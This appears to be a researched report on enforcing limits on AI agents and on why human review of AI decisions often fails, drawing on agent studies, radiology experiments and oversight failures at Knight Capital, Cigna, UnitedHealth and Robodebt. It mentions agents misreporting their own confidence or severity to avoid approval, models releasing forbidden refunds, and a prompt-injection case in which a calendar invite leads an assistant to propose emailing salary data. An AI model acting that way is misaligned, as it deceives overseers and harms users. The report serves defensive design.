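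Refusal has to be the default because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might try. If the insurer gives the agent a new tool for changing customers' bank details and forgets to update the table, the enforcement point refuses any request to use the tool under rule 6. If the default were to allow such requests, the agent could redirect a payment to any account and still satisfy rule 1. *Approval threshold* (Rijo, 2026) describes a similar default in an open-source agent for buying advertisements from the industry body IAB Tech Lab, which holds every booking for approval unless somebody has switched on automatic approval.

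Strict refusal can lower task scores. One version of *POLAR* refuses any change that it can't find a reliable way to undo. With a small model, this raised the average score on airline tasks from 0.351 to 0.462 but lowered it on retail tasks from 0.213 to 0.113.

The model must also be unable to write the fields that the rules depend on. If the agent supplied its own error estimate, it could enter 1 percent for the broken fence, and the insurer would pay the claim automatically. Overconfidence or a misleading sentence in an invoice would have the same effect as dishonesty. The amount is an exception because the agent has to propose one, which is safe as long as the enforcement point pays the same amount that it checks. In their checklist, Surapani and colleagues ask whether any authorisation depends on the model being truthful about its intent. They consider this one of two questions that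 most deployments can't yet answer satisfactorily.

An approval should cover one exact action, work only once and expire. The enforcement point can store each approval with a code calculated from the claim number, the amount and the account. If the agent changes the amount from $1,550 to $5,150, the code no longer matches and the adjuster has to decide again. Limiting the approval to one use prevents a second payment. The approval should expire because circumstances can change; the customer may have withdrawn the claim, for example. The Ad Context Protocol, a standard for advertising agents that Rijo describes, allows a human review requirement to be downgraded only with a written reason, an approver's email address and an approval no more than 24 hours old.

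Models are unreliable at determining how far an approval extends. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) tested 13 small models on queues of ten items in which the seventh was forbidden. In some queues, the forbidden item was a refund above the approval limit that no manager had approved. A similar, correctly approved item in third place could lead a model to release the forbidden one too. One option in *POLAR* has a related weakness. It allows an action if the user's recent messages contain a word of consent, so a "yes" to one question could authorise something else.

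Someone other than the person who wrote a new limit should approve it. A manager with a growing backlog has a reason to raise the limit, and anyone can type 12,500 for 1,250. The agent should have no access to the table. The Ad Context Protocol's documentation states the principle: "This boundary is a human decision, not a technical default." The protocol also has modes that show what a threshold would block before it blocks anything. An insurer could similarly run version 13 on last month's claims and show the approver which payments would change.

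Finally, a fault must stop the action. If the program that estimates errors fails to respond, the enforcement point should hold the claim. Software that pays unless it receives an objection would pay every claim during an outage. A fault is harder to handle if it occurs after the enforcement point has instructed the bank but before the reply arrives. Retrying could pay the customer twice, so each payment needs a unique reference that lets the bank recognise a duplicate. Holding claims also delays honest customers, and the insurer needs enough adjusters to take over if the fault lasts.

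### Published designs

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for authorising agents' actions. Some match the properties above, such as a check outside the model and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Others require that the organisation can trace every action to a person and that no agent delegates more authority than it received.

Their example is an assistant whose user asks for a summary of the week's meetings. One invitation contains a sentence asking for the user's salary details to be sent to an outside address. The assistant proposes to look up the salary and email it. The enforcement point denies both actions because the user delegated only permission to read the calendar and an outsider's text prompted the actions. It can do this without recognising the sentence as an attack. The user can then review the denial and confirm it, approve the action once or narrow the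 permission. The same approach would protect the insurer from instructions that a fraudster hides in an invoice.

Existing methods are weakest at limiting what an agent can learn by combining permitted lookups. An insurer's agent might properly read a customer's address, a list of stolen valuables and a note about holiday dates, which together would be useful to a burglar. A system can easily add up a day's payments, but nobody has a comparable way to add up what an agent could infer. The ten families of methods in the review each address this problem only partly at best.

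*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for security teams at financial firms. The system sorts actions into three tiers.

| Tier | Typical actions | What the system requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reversible work, such as summarising an alert or looking up a known threat | Nothing, so the agent acts alone |
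| 2 | Actions of medium impact, reversible containment, draft notices to a regulator | An analyst's countersignature |
| 3 | Actions that are severe, hard to reverse, affect customers or bind the firm towards a regulator | A named person's explicit approval, with a recorded justification |

Each task starts with a record of the user's role, the permitted tools and data, and an expiry time. Nothing can widen these permissions while the task is running, and if the record is missing, the system refuses the action. The log is append-only, so staff correct an entry by adding another.

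A weaker part of the design is that the main AI agent assigns the tiers itself, based on the action's type, severity and reversibility and on the system's confidence. An agent that underestimates an action's severity can therefore send it to tier 1, where nobody has to approve it. The log records the agent's reasons, but a reviewer may read them only after the damage is done. It would be safer for ordinary software to assign the tier from a fixed list of actions. Fatouros and colleagues plan to compare the agent's choices with labelled examples, but have not yet carried out their evaluation.

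The Financial Stability Board's June 2026 draft lists controls for agents that execute financial transactions, especially with customers' money. They include human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value, restrictions on direct access to payment systems, and an audit trail of the agent's transactions. The claims table satisfies the first control at $5,000, although the Board leaves the value to each firm. The second could be stricter than the table, because the draft adds that a person should act as intermediary for execution. Read literally, this would rule out even the automatic $200 payment for spoiled food. If an enforcement point holds the credentials, the agent has no direct access to the payment system, even without a person as intermediary. That seems enough for small sums that the insurer can recover. The Board also suggests giving each agent its own identifier. Without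 one, a log might show that "the claims system" made a payment but not which of twenty agents requested it.

### An older legal duty: the Market Access Rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, in 2010, and it requires US stockbrokers to enforce limits in this way. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without going through the broker's checks, so a program could place thousands of orders before anyone at the broker noticed.

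The rule requires brokers with market access to have controls reasonably designed to block certain orders before they reach the market, whether a person or a program sends them. These include orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, and orders that look erroneous because of their price, size or repetition. A review after the trade would be too late, because the broker may already have to pay for the shares. The controls must generally be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer can't relax them. The broker must also review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

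A capital threshold limits many orders together, but the claims table has no equivalent limit. Its $2,500 daily total applies to each payee, so software could still repeat the same small error with thousands of customers. An insurer that normally pays $300,000 a day automatically could refer every further payment to an adjuster once the day's total reaches $400,000. That would catch a sudden surge, but the insurer would need to audit samples to find a small, steady overpayment. A legal duty doesn't guarantee working controls either, since the rule requiring capital thresholds was already in force when faulty software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012.

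### What enforcement cannot do

A limit doesn't prevent mistakes that fall within it. In another of Stettler and colleagues' tests, a customer demanded an immediate refund of $1,200, and the agent was supposed to pay nothing and pass the request on. The software capped each refund at $500. Across 60 runs with six models, no refund above $500 went through, although only one attempt tested the cap. In nine runs, however, the agent issued a $500 refund that the customer hadn't agreed to accept instead. The software allowed all nine because they were within the limit. The cap kept each mistake to $500, but preventing the mistakes would have required another rule, such as requiring the customer's recorded acceptance.

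Some rules, such as "settle the claim fairly", are hard to express as conditions that software can check. Shang and colleagues trained a separate model to judge proposed actions against rules written in ordinary language. It let forbidden calls through in about 8 percent of the cases designed to cause them, which was better than relying on the agent's own prompt, but it also blocked 6 to 7 percent of the legitimate cases. Such a model is useful as an extra filter, but software can check amounts, dates and accounts exactly, so an insurer has no reason to rely on the model for those.

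Enforcement can't correct a badly chosen limit. If the insurer has underestimated the error rate, the enforcement point will still apply the $1,250 limit. Referring more claims to people doesn't always help, because approvers who receive too many requests may stop reading them.

Li and Zhao argue that organisations usually document the normal case and leave out the cases in which the rule has failed. They distinguish failures that a different threshold would fix from failures caused by a missing variable. If wrong payments cluster between $1,000 and $1,250, the insurer can lower the limit. If they cluster among customers who changed their bank details the day before, a lower limit would mostly delay honest customers, and the table needs a new condition. This second pattern shows up only if the log records when the details changed, which is a reason to log more facts than the current rules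 use.

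## How often do human reviewers catch the AI's errors?

The insurer's payment limit was based on the assumption that an adjuster catches 80 percent of the AI's wrong proposals. Experiments rarely find a rate that high. In most of them, reviewers caught fewer than half of the wrong proposals they were given, and in a trial with more than a thousand people they caught about one in seven.

### Approval prompts in Claude Code

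Anthropic sells Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software. Under manual approval, the agent asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people answer those requests.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

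The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 percent. Auto mode, in which a separate model blocks commands that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so combining the two checks would have raised the total from 937 to 943 and still missed 110.

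Detection also fell as the sessions went on. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, where people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

Anthropic has an interest in these results, because it published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default and promotes the mode as a way to get more work out of the agent. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than a developer at work. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real errors are subtle. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused, which matters more for the 89 percent than for the 13.6 percent,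 because a check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command. With more than a thousand testers, chance could have shifted the human figure by only about two percentage points. That figure is good evidence that people miss most dangerous commands in a long series of routine prompts, but it can't be used to estimate how often an adjuster reviewing a claims file would catch errors.

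In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone is little evidence of how carefully they review, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, so they are evidently reading the plans. The rejection rate doesn't measure how often they catch errors, because some users may just prefer another approach.

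Many users have also reduced the number of approval prompts by writing rules that exempt some commands. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written such a rule, and nearly all of these users had one broad enough to allow practically any command.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

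### Wrong advice to experts

Approving commands in a test environment differs from exercising professional judgement. Much of the evidence on experts comes from radiology, where researchers can show the same image to many readers and compare their answers with a known diagnosis.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists gave each image a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

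A later experiment tested whether an AI's false alarms mislead doctors who look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 cases with and without AI. The table shows how experience affected the results of both experiments. The last two columns cover only scans on which the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Each group made 30 readings of these scans with AI and 30 without.

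| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Brain scans rated unremarkable without AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both cases. The most experienced readers were not misled by false aneurysms, but even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the mammograms on which the AI was wrong. The mammography figures may slightly understate how often radiologists rejected bad advice, because a reader could reject the AI's category and then choose another wrong one.

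*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. Dratsch and colleagues also compared correct advice only with incorrect advice, without testing how readers did with no advice. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate correctly even without a misleading suggestion.

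A University of Nottingham study, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, tested ten readers who interpreted mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71 percent of these cancers unaided, but only 39 percent with the AI. *Automation bias in action* reports that the readers worked in Britain's breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. The drop is therefore hard to attribute to inexperience, although the numbers of readers and missed cancers were small.

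Its readers handled the AI's false alarms much better. The share of wrongly marked normal mammograms that they correctly cleared rose from 21 percent unaided to 39 percent with the AI. The AI attached a score to each mark, and low scores may have reassured them. On one normal mammogram, where the highest score was 35 out of 100, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did with the AI.

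A missed cancer, unlike a false alarm, leaves nothing on the screen for the reviewer to examine. The summary of the ceiling claim had the same kind of error when it left out the plumber's note about a slow leak. In an experiment with written text, however, omissions were no harder to catch than objective errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages that researchers had seeded with errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

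### Why reviewers miss errors

The Nottingham study used eye-tracking cameras to look for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. When readers had the AI's help, they fixed their gaze on images with missed cancers slightly less often (0.44 times a second instead of 0.47) and for slightly less time (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56). These differences seem too small to explain the whole fall in detection. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and then dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

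Anchoring is a related problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) review research on oversight in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* and note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. An adjuster who would have estimated the ceiling repair at $1,200 might see the AI's figure of $1,550, check only whether it is plausible, and sign.

Warnings don't reliably stop reviewers from accepting an AI's errors. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even when they knew the system was unreliable. So the EU AI Act's requirement that systems enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias is unlikely to be enough by itself.

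Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. People who search images miss a larger share of targets as the targets become less common, according to Harvard radiology professor Jeremy Wolfe in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). Cancer is present in about 0.4 percent of North American screening mammograms. If an adjuster reviews 60 AI decisions on claims each day and 2 percent are wrong, the adjuster will see about one error a day. Experiments usually have much higher error rates. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, 30 percent of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong, so reviewers in ordinary work could do worse than the participants did.

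People under time pressure tend to look for shortcuts. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many still tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or the kinds of answer the AI tended to misjudge.

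Experienced software developers take shortcuts too. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. These shortcuts save time and usually work, but they miss departures from the plan and faults that the tests don't cover. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. They are therefore likely to pay the least attention when a trusted agent makes a mistake in a task that seems safe.

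### Loss of skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system can do, the less practice its human operators get, and the less they know about the situation when they have to take over. An adjuster who hasn't settled a routine claim in two years may no longer know what a normal plumbing invoice looks like.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the colon that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres switched the AI off on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before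 its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

The share of unaided procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower.

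This would be a remarkably fast loss of skill, so other explanations are worth considering. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients differed between the two periods in ways the adjustment may not fully capture. The study also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon, which strongly affects how much they find. With the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of procedures, according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, which is also below the 28.4 percent they had achieved before they had any AI. Either the AI helped very little, or something besides skill had changed, such as the mix of patients.

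Two other studies found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after, with no significant change. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for the patients' characteristics, that last figure was no different from the starting level, so the doctors had neither lost skill nor kept the gain. The study can't exclude a moderate loss, partly because some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 procedures after the AI was removed.

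The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline in detection in rooms without AI. It ran for three years at a single centre with AI in half of its procedure rooms, and analysed 4,712 patients, matched to make the two groups similar.

The evidence that AI use erodes doctors' skill in colonoscopy is therefore weak, and Budzyń and colleagues have since described their work as hypothesis-generating. But these studies probably understate the risk to skill from more extensive automation. A doctor with an AI tool still performs every colonoscopy and looks at the whole colon, whereas adjusters at an insurer that automates routine claims stop settling those claims altogether.

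Some loss of practice may be acceptable. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and can give more attention to other parts. They consider this unsafe only if the organisation fails to preserve the skills it will need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off. An insurer could have each adjuster settle a few ordinary claims a week from the original documents, without the AI's summary or suggested amount.

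### When people and AI do better

AI assistance often improves people's overall results. Technology Networks' *AI Support Improves Accuracy in Breast Cancer Screening* reports on a Dutch study in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately when the AI directed their attention to suspicious areas. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised colonoscopy trials, which found that doctors detected adenomas in 44.7 percent of procedures with AI and 36.7 percent without it.

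These results are compatible with reviewers catching few of the AI's errors. Suppose an adjuster working alone gets 90 percent of claims right and the AI gets 98 percent right. If the adjuster accepts every proposal, accuracy rises to 98 percent even though the adjuster catches none of the AI's errors. An organisation could reasonably welcome that improvement, but it would be wrong to count the adjuster as a safeguard.

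Having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer might reduce anchoring. The Nottingham readers found 71 percent of the cancers the AI missed when they worked unaided, so an initial reading without the AI would have put many of those cancers on record. The study didn't test whether readers would stand by their first opinion after seeing the AI's. Deciding first also takes more time, because the reviewer has to do the whole job. An insurer might reserve this method for large claims and denials, and have software send any disagreement between the adjuster and the AI to a second adjuster.

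Showing reviewers more than the AI's answer also helps them catch errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations three times, with at least a month between readings. They read them first unaided, then with AI suggestions, then with suggestions plus a heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI. The researchers secretly shifted 30 percent of the suggestions by one category. The heatmaps cut the share of biased decisions among the least experienced readers from 41.7 to 20.0 percent.

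Even with heatmaps, about one in five altered suggestions still led to a biased decision, or about one in six among the most experienced radiologists. Each experience group had just two radiologists, and because the heatmaps always came last, some of the improvement may reflect familiarity with the task. A heatmap also comes from the same AI that made the mistake. For a claim, the invoice and photographs are better evidence because they don't depend on the AI's interpretation.

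Another approach is to send people fewer cases, chosen so that a larger share contain errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong. Adjusters who hurry through all 1,000 and catch 30 percent of the errors will find 6. If software instead selects 100 claims that include 12 of the errors, and adjusters with more time catch 70 percent of those, they will find about 8 with a tenth of the reviews. The selection has to be good, because no one reviews the claims containing the other 8 errors. If the 100 claims included fewer than 9 of the errors, reviewing all 1,000 would catch more.

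Weak selection of cases for review also leaves errors rare among the cases reviewers see. In Wolfe's example, removing half of all screening mammograms from the readers' workload would at best double the share with cancer, from 0.4 to 0.8 percent.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI that flags likely payment errors in the main US food assistance programme for a person to review. It assumes that 80 percent of flags are real errors and that reviewers correct 80 percent of those. The correction rate is untested, and it affects how many jurisdictions would reach the study's target. With review of flagged cases alone, 17 would reach it if reviewers corrected 60 percent of the real errors flagged, and 21 would if they corrected all of them. Adding ordinary review raises the numbers to 24 and 27.

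The results change little within that range, but the range may be too optimistic. The physicians who reviewed drafted messages caught at most about a third of the errors. A caseworker could do better, because each flag identifies a suspected error and four in five flags are correct, but how much better would have to be measured.

### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues proposed four conditions for effective oversight in a 2024 paper, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They argue that a person is an effective overseer if and only if all four hold. Faas and colleagues explain them as follows:

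- **Causal power:** the person has the means to intervene and reduce the risk.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough to recognise the risk and deal with it.
- **Self-control:** the person is in charge of their own actions, and is not exhausted or drunk, for example.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person is motivated to do the job properly.

In Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, Langer and Sterz connect the conditions for effective oversight to responsibility. They hold that an overseer is effective exactly when that person is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. An organisation therefore can't fairly hold an adjuster responsible for a wrong payment if it withheld the evidence or the power to refuse.

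The conditions overlap with the Financial Stability Board's ability, authority and incentive, but usefully add self-control. The Claude Code testers could refuse any command and the dangerous ones were easy to recognise, yet their detection rate fell by more than two thirds as the prompts accumulated. Their powers and training were the same at the fiftieth prompt as at the first, so a description of those alone would not have revealed the decline.

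The condition that failed in the Nottingham study is harder to identify. The readers were experienced professionals who could overrule the AI and see the full image, and there was no sign that they were tired or careless. They still missed most of the cancers that the AI had missed. Automation bias may have reduced their self-control, or the AI's failure to flag the cancers may have limited their access to the relevant facts. Either explanation preserves the theory, but it also means that an organisation can't confirm that the conditions hold just by checking reviewers' authority, qualifications and the information on their screen. It also has to find out how many errors they catch.

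## Why does oversight that exists only on paper fail?

Reviewers miss errors for psychological reasons, but sometimes their organisation has given them little chance of catching any. The result is nominal oversight, which is written down or formally assigned but has no effect on decisions. It has been at issue in cases involving a US stockbroker, two US health insurers and an Australian government department. Only one of the four used a predictive model that people would now call AI. The others used conventional software, which makes their failures easier to trace to management.

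### A limit that no software enforced

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software began making trades that nobody wanted. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of the software's eight servers. The eighth still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Knight had since moved the function that stopped this old code when an order was complete, and had not retested the code, so it kept sending orders. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

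Knight accumulated the unwanted shares in an account with a $2 million position limit, but it had not connected that account to any automated control on the firm's overall exposure. At the average pace, the positions would have passed the limit in about a second. By the time the orders stopped, they totaled about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit.

Senior staff saw the positions grow as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring program raised no alerts and didn't display the limits, so they had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. The account mixed positions from several sources, so it was hard to tell where the growing ones came from. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and the old code then started running on those too.

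Knight had also missed warnings. Its systems sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. Ten months earlier, leftover test data had cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved without asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Knight settled in October 2013 without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $12 million and agreed to have an independent consultant review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The payment was less than 3 percent of the trading loss, so the loss itself was a much stronger reason to connect the limits.

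### Reviews that last about a second

Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. The insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), which checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on the list of those Cigna accepts for the test or treatment. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor to sign the denial.

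In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported from internal records of this process that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take 40 hours at the average speed. A former Cigna doctor said that signing a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

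Cost explains much of this. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests themselves. Cigna had therefore paid many small claims without review, as the threshold formula would recommend. PxDx made it cheap to deny them instead. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If the executives' figures are right, a proper review of each denial would have cost more than the denial saved, so hiring enough doctors to do those reviews would have wiped out the savings.

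Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine tests with the right diagnosis codes, and that no patient is refused care, since the review happens after treatment. Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed by both sides in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna disputed the 1.2-second figure. It said its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and can work quickly because the policy already reflects the medical evidence.

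This defence is partly reasonable, since checking whether a code is on a list takes almost no time and the denial may well be right under the policy. But software can do that check without a doctor. A doctor adds something only by considering what the list leaves out, such as the patient's symptoms, and that requires opening the file.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their main claim, for benefits under their health plans, but let some of them pursue two other claims. Such a ruling doesn't decide the merits, according to Courthouse News. In August 2026 the two sides proposed new deadlines in *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), under which arguments over whether the two remaining plaintiffs can represent other patients would run from October 2026 to March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November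 2027, and no court has yet ruled on whether the process is lawful.

### Pressure to agree with a prediction

Medicare Advantage plans are private health plans, largely paid for by the US government, for people who are over 65 or disabled. UnitedHealth Group, which runs the largest insurer in this market, bought naviHealth in 2020 to manage patients' care after they leave hospital. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, uses the records of similar patients to estimate how many days a patient will need in a nursing facility.

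Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, described a patient for whom naviHealth's algorithm predicted 16.6 days of care. A naviHealth doctor cited that figure and found that the patient no longer qualified for care. The denial came two days later. UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth, which was working for a different insurer.

STAT also obtained internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1 percent of the days predicted. *Reports and lawsuits allege UnitedHealth uses AI algorithms to cut off care* quotes a passage in which former employees said they risked discipline or even dismissal if their patients missed the target, even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. For a prediction of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If the target applied to the average across an employee's patients, the employee could let one stay longer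 only by sending others home early. Such a target also makes the algorithm look accurate, because patients leave on about the day it predicted.

UnitedHealth disputes this account. It told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that bought naviHealth, has said the tool is not used to make coverage determinations, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

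Staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined the company's records for a report published in October 2024. They found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurer, initially denied 1.4 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6 percent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed them. The increase is weak evidence about the algorithm, because stricter human reviewers could also have caused it. UnitedHealthcare also says that nH Predict did not decide admissions and that only people could issue final denials.

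After a review of 280,000 pages, two senators wrote in a July 2026 letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) that insurers' employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine recommendations.

The claims about pressure on staff are still allegations, but a lawsuit in Minnesota may settle them. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over records going back to November 2017 of how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. Those records should show whether disagreeing with the algorithm harmed anyone's career. In August 2026 the parties were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have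 until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

### Removing the people who checked

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to reclaim what it believed were welfare overpayments. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its July 2023 report.

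A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. Before Robodebt, government employees investigated when the two sets of records disagreed, for example by asking an employer for payslips. They handled about 20,000 cases a year. Under Robodebt, the system sent up to 20,000 letters a week, and the people who received them had to explain the difference themselves. If they didn't respond, or no longer had their payslips, the software spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt.

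Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging the earnings over the year gives $1,000 for every fortnight, so the person seems to have concealed $13,000 while on benefits, despite reporting everything correctly. An employee with the payslips would have seen the mistake immediately. Early letters even left out the phone number of the team that handled these cases.

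Australian social security law treats a decision made by the department's computer as a decision by the department's secretary, its most senior official. On paper, the secretary was therefore responsible for every debt, although in many cases no official had considered whether the person owed the money.

Ministers and officials defended averaging as a long-established practice. The department had used it before, but on a much smaller scale and usually with an employee looking at the case. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. Scott Morrison, who developed the proposal as social services minister and later became prime minister, rejected the Commission's findings against him.

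The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Restoring the employees would have prevented many of Robodebt's errors, but only if they had looked for better evidence. An employee who simply approved each averaged debt would have made the same unlawful demand. This is close to the main argument of Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also found that the policies still make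 it easier to adopt a flawed system, because the government can answer objections by promising a human check when it should have fixed or abandoned the system.

Green also argues that such policies shift responsibility from the officials and vendors who chose the system to the employees who operate it. He would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then let the public review its case.

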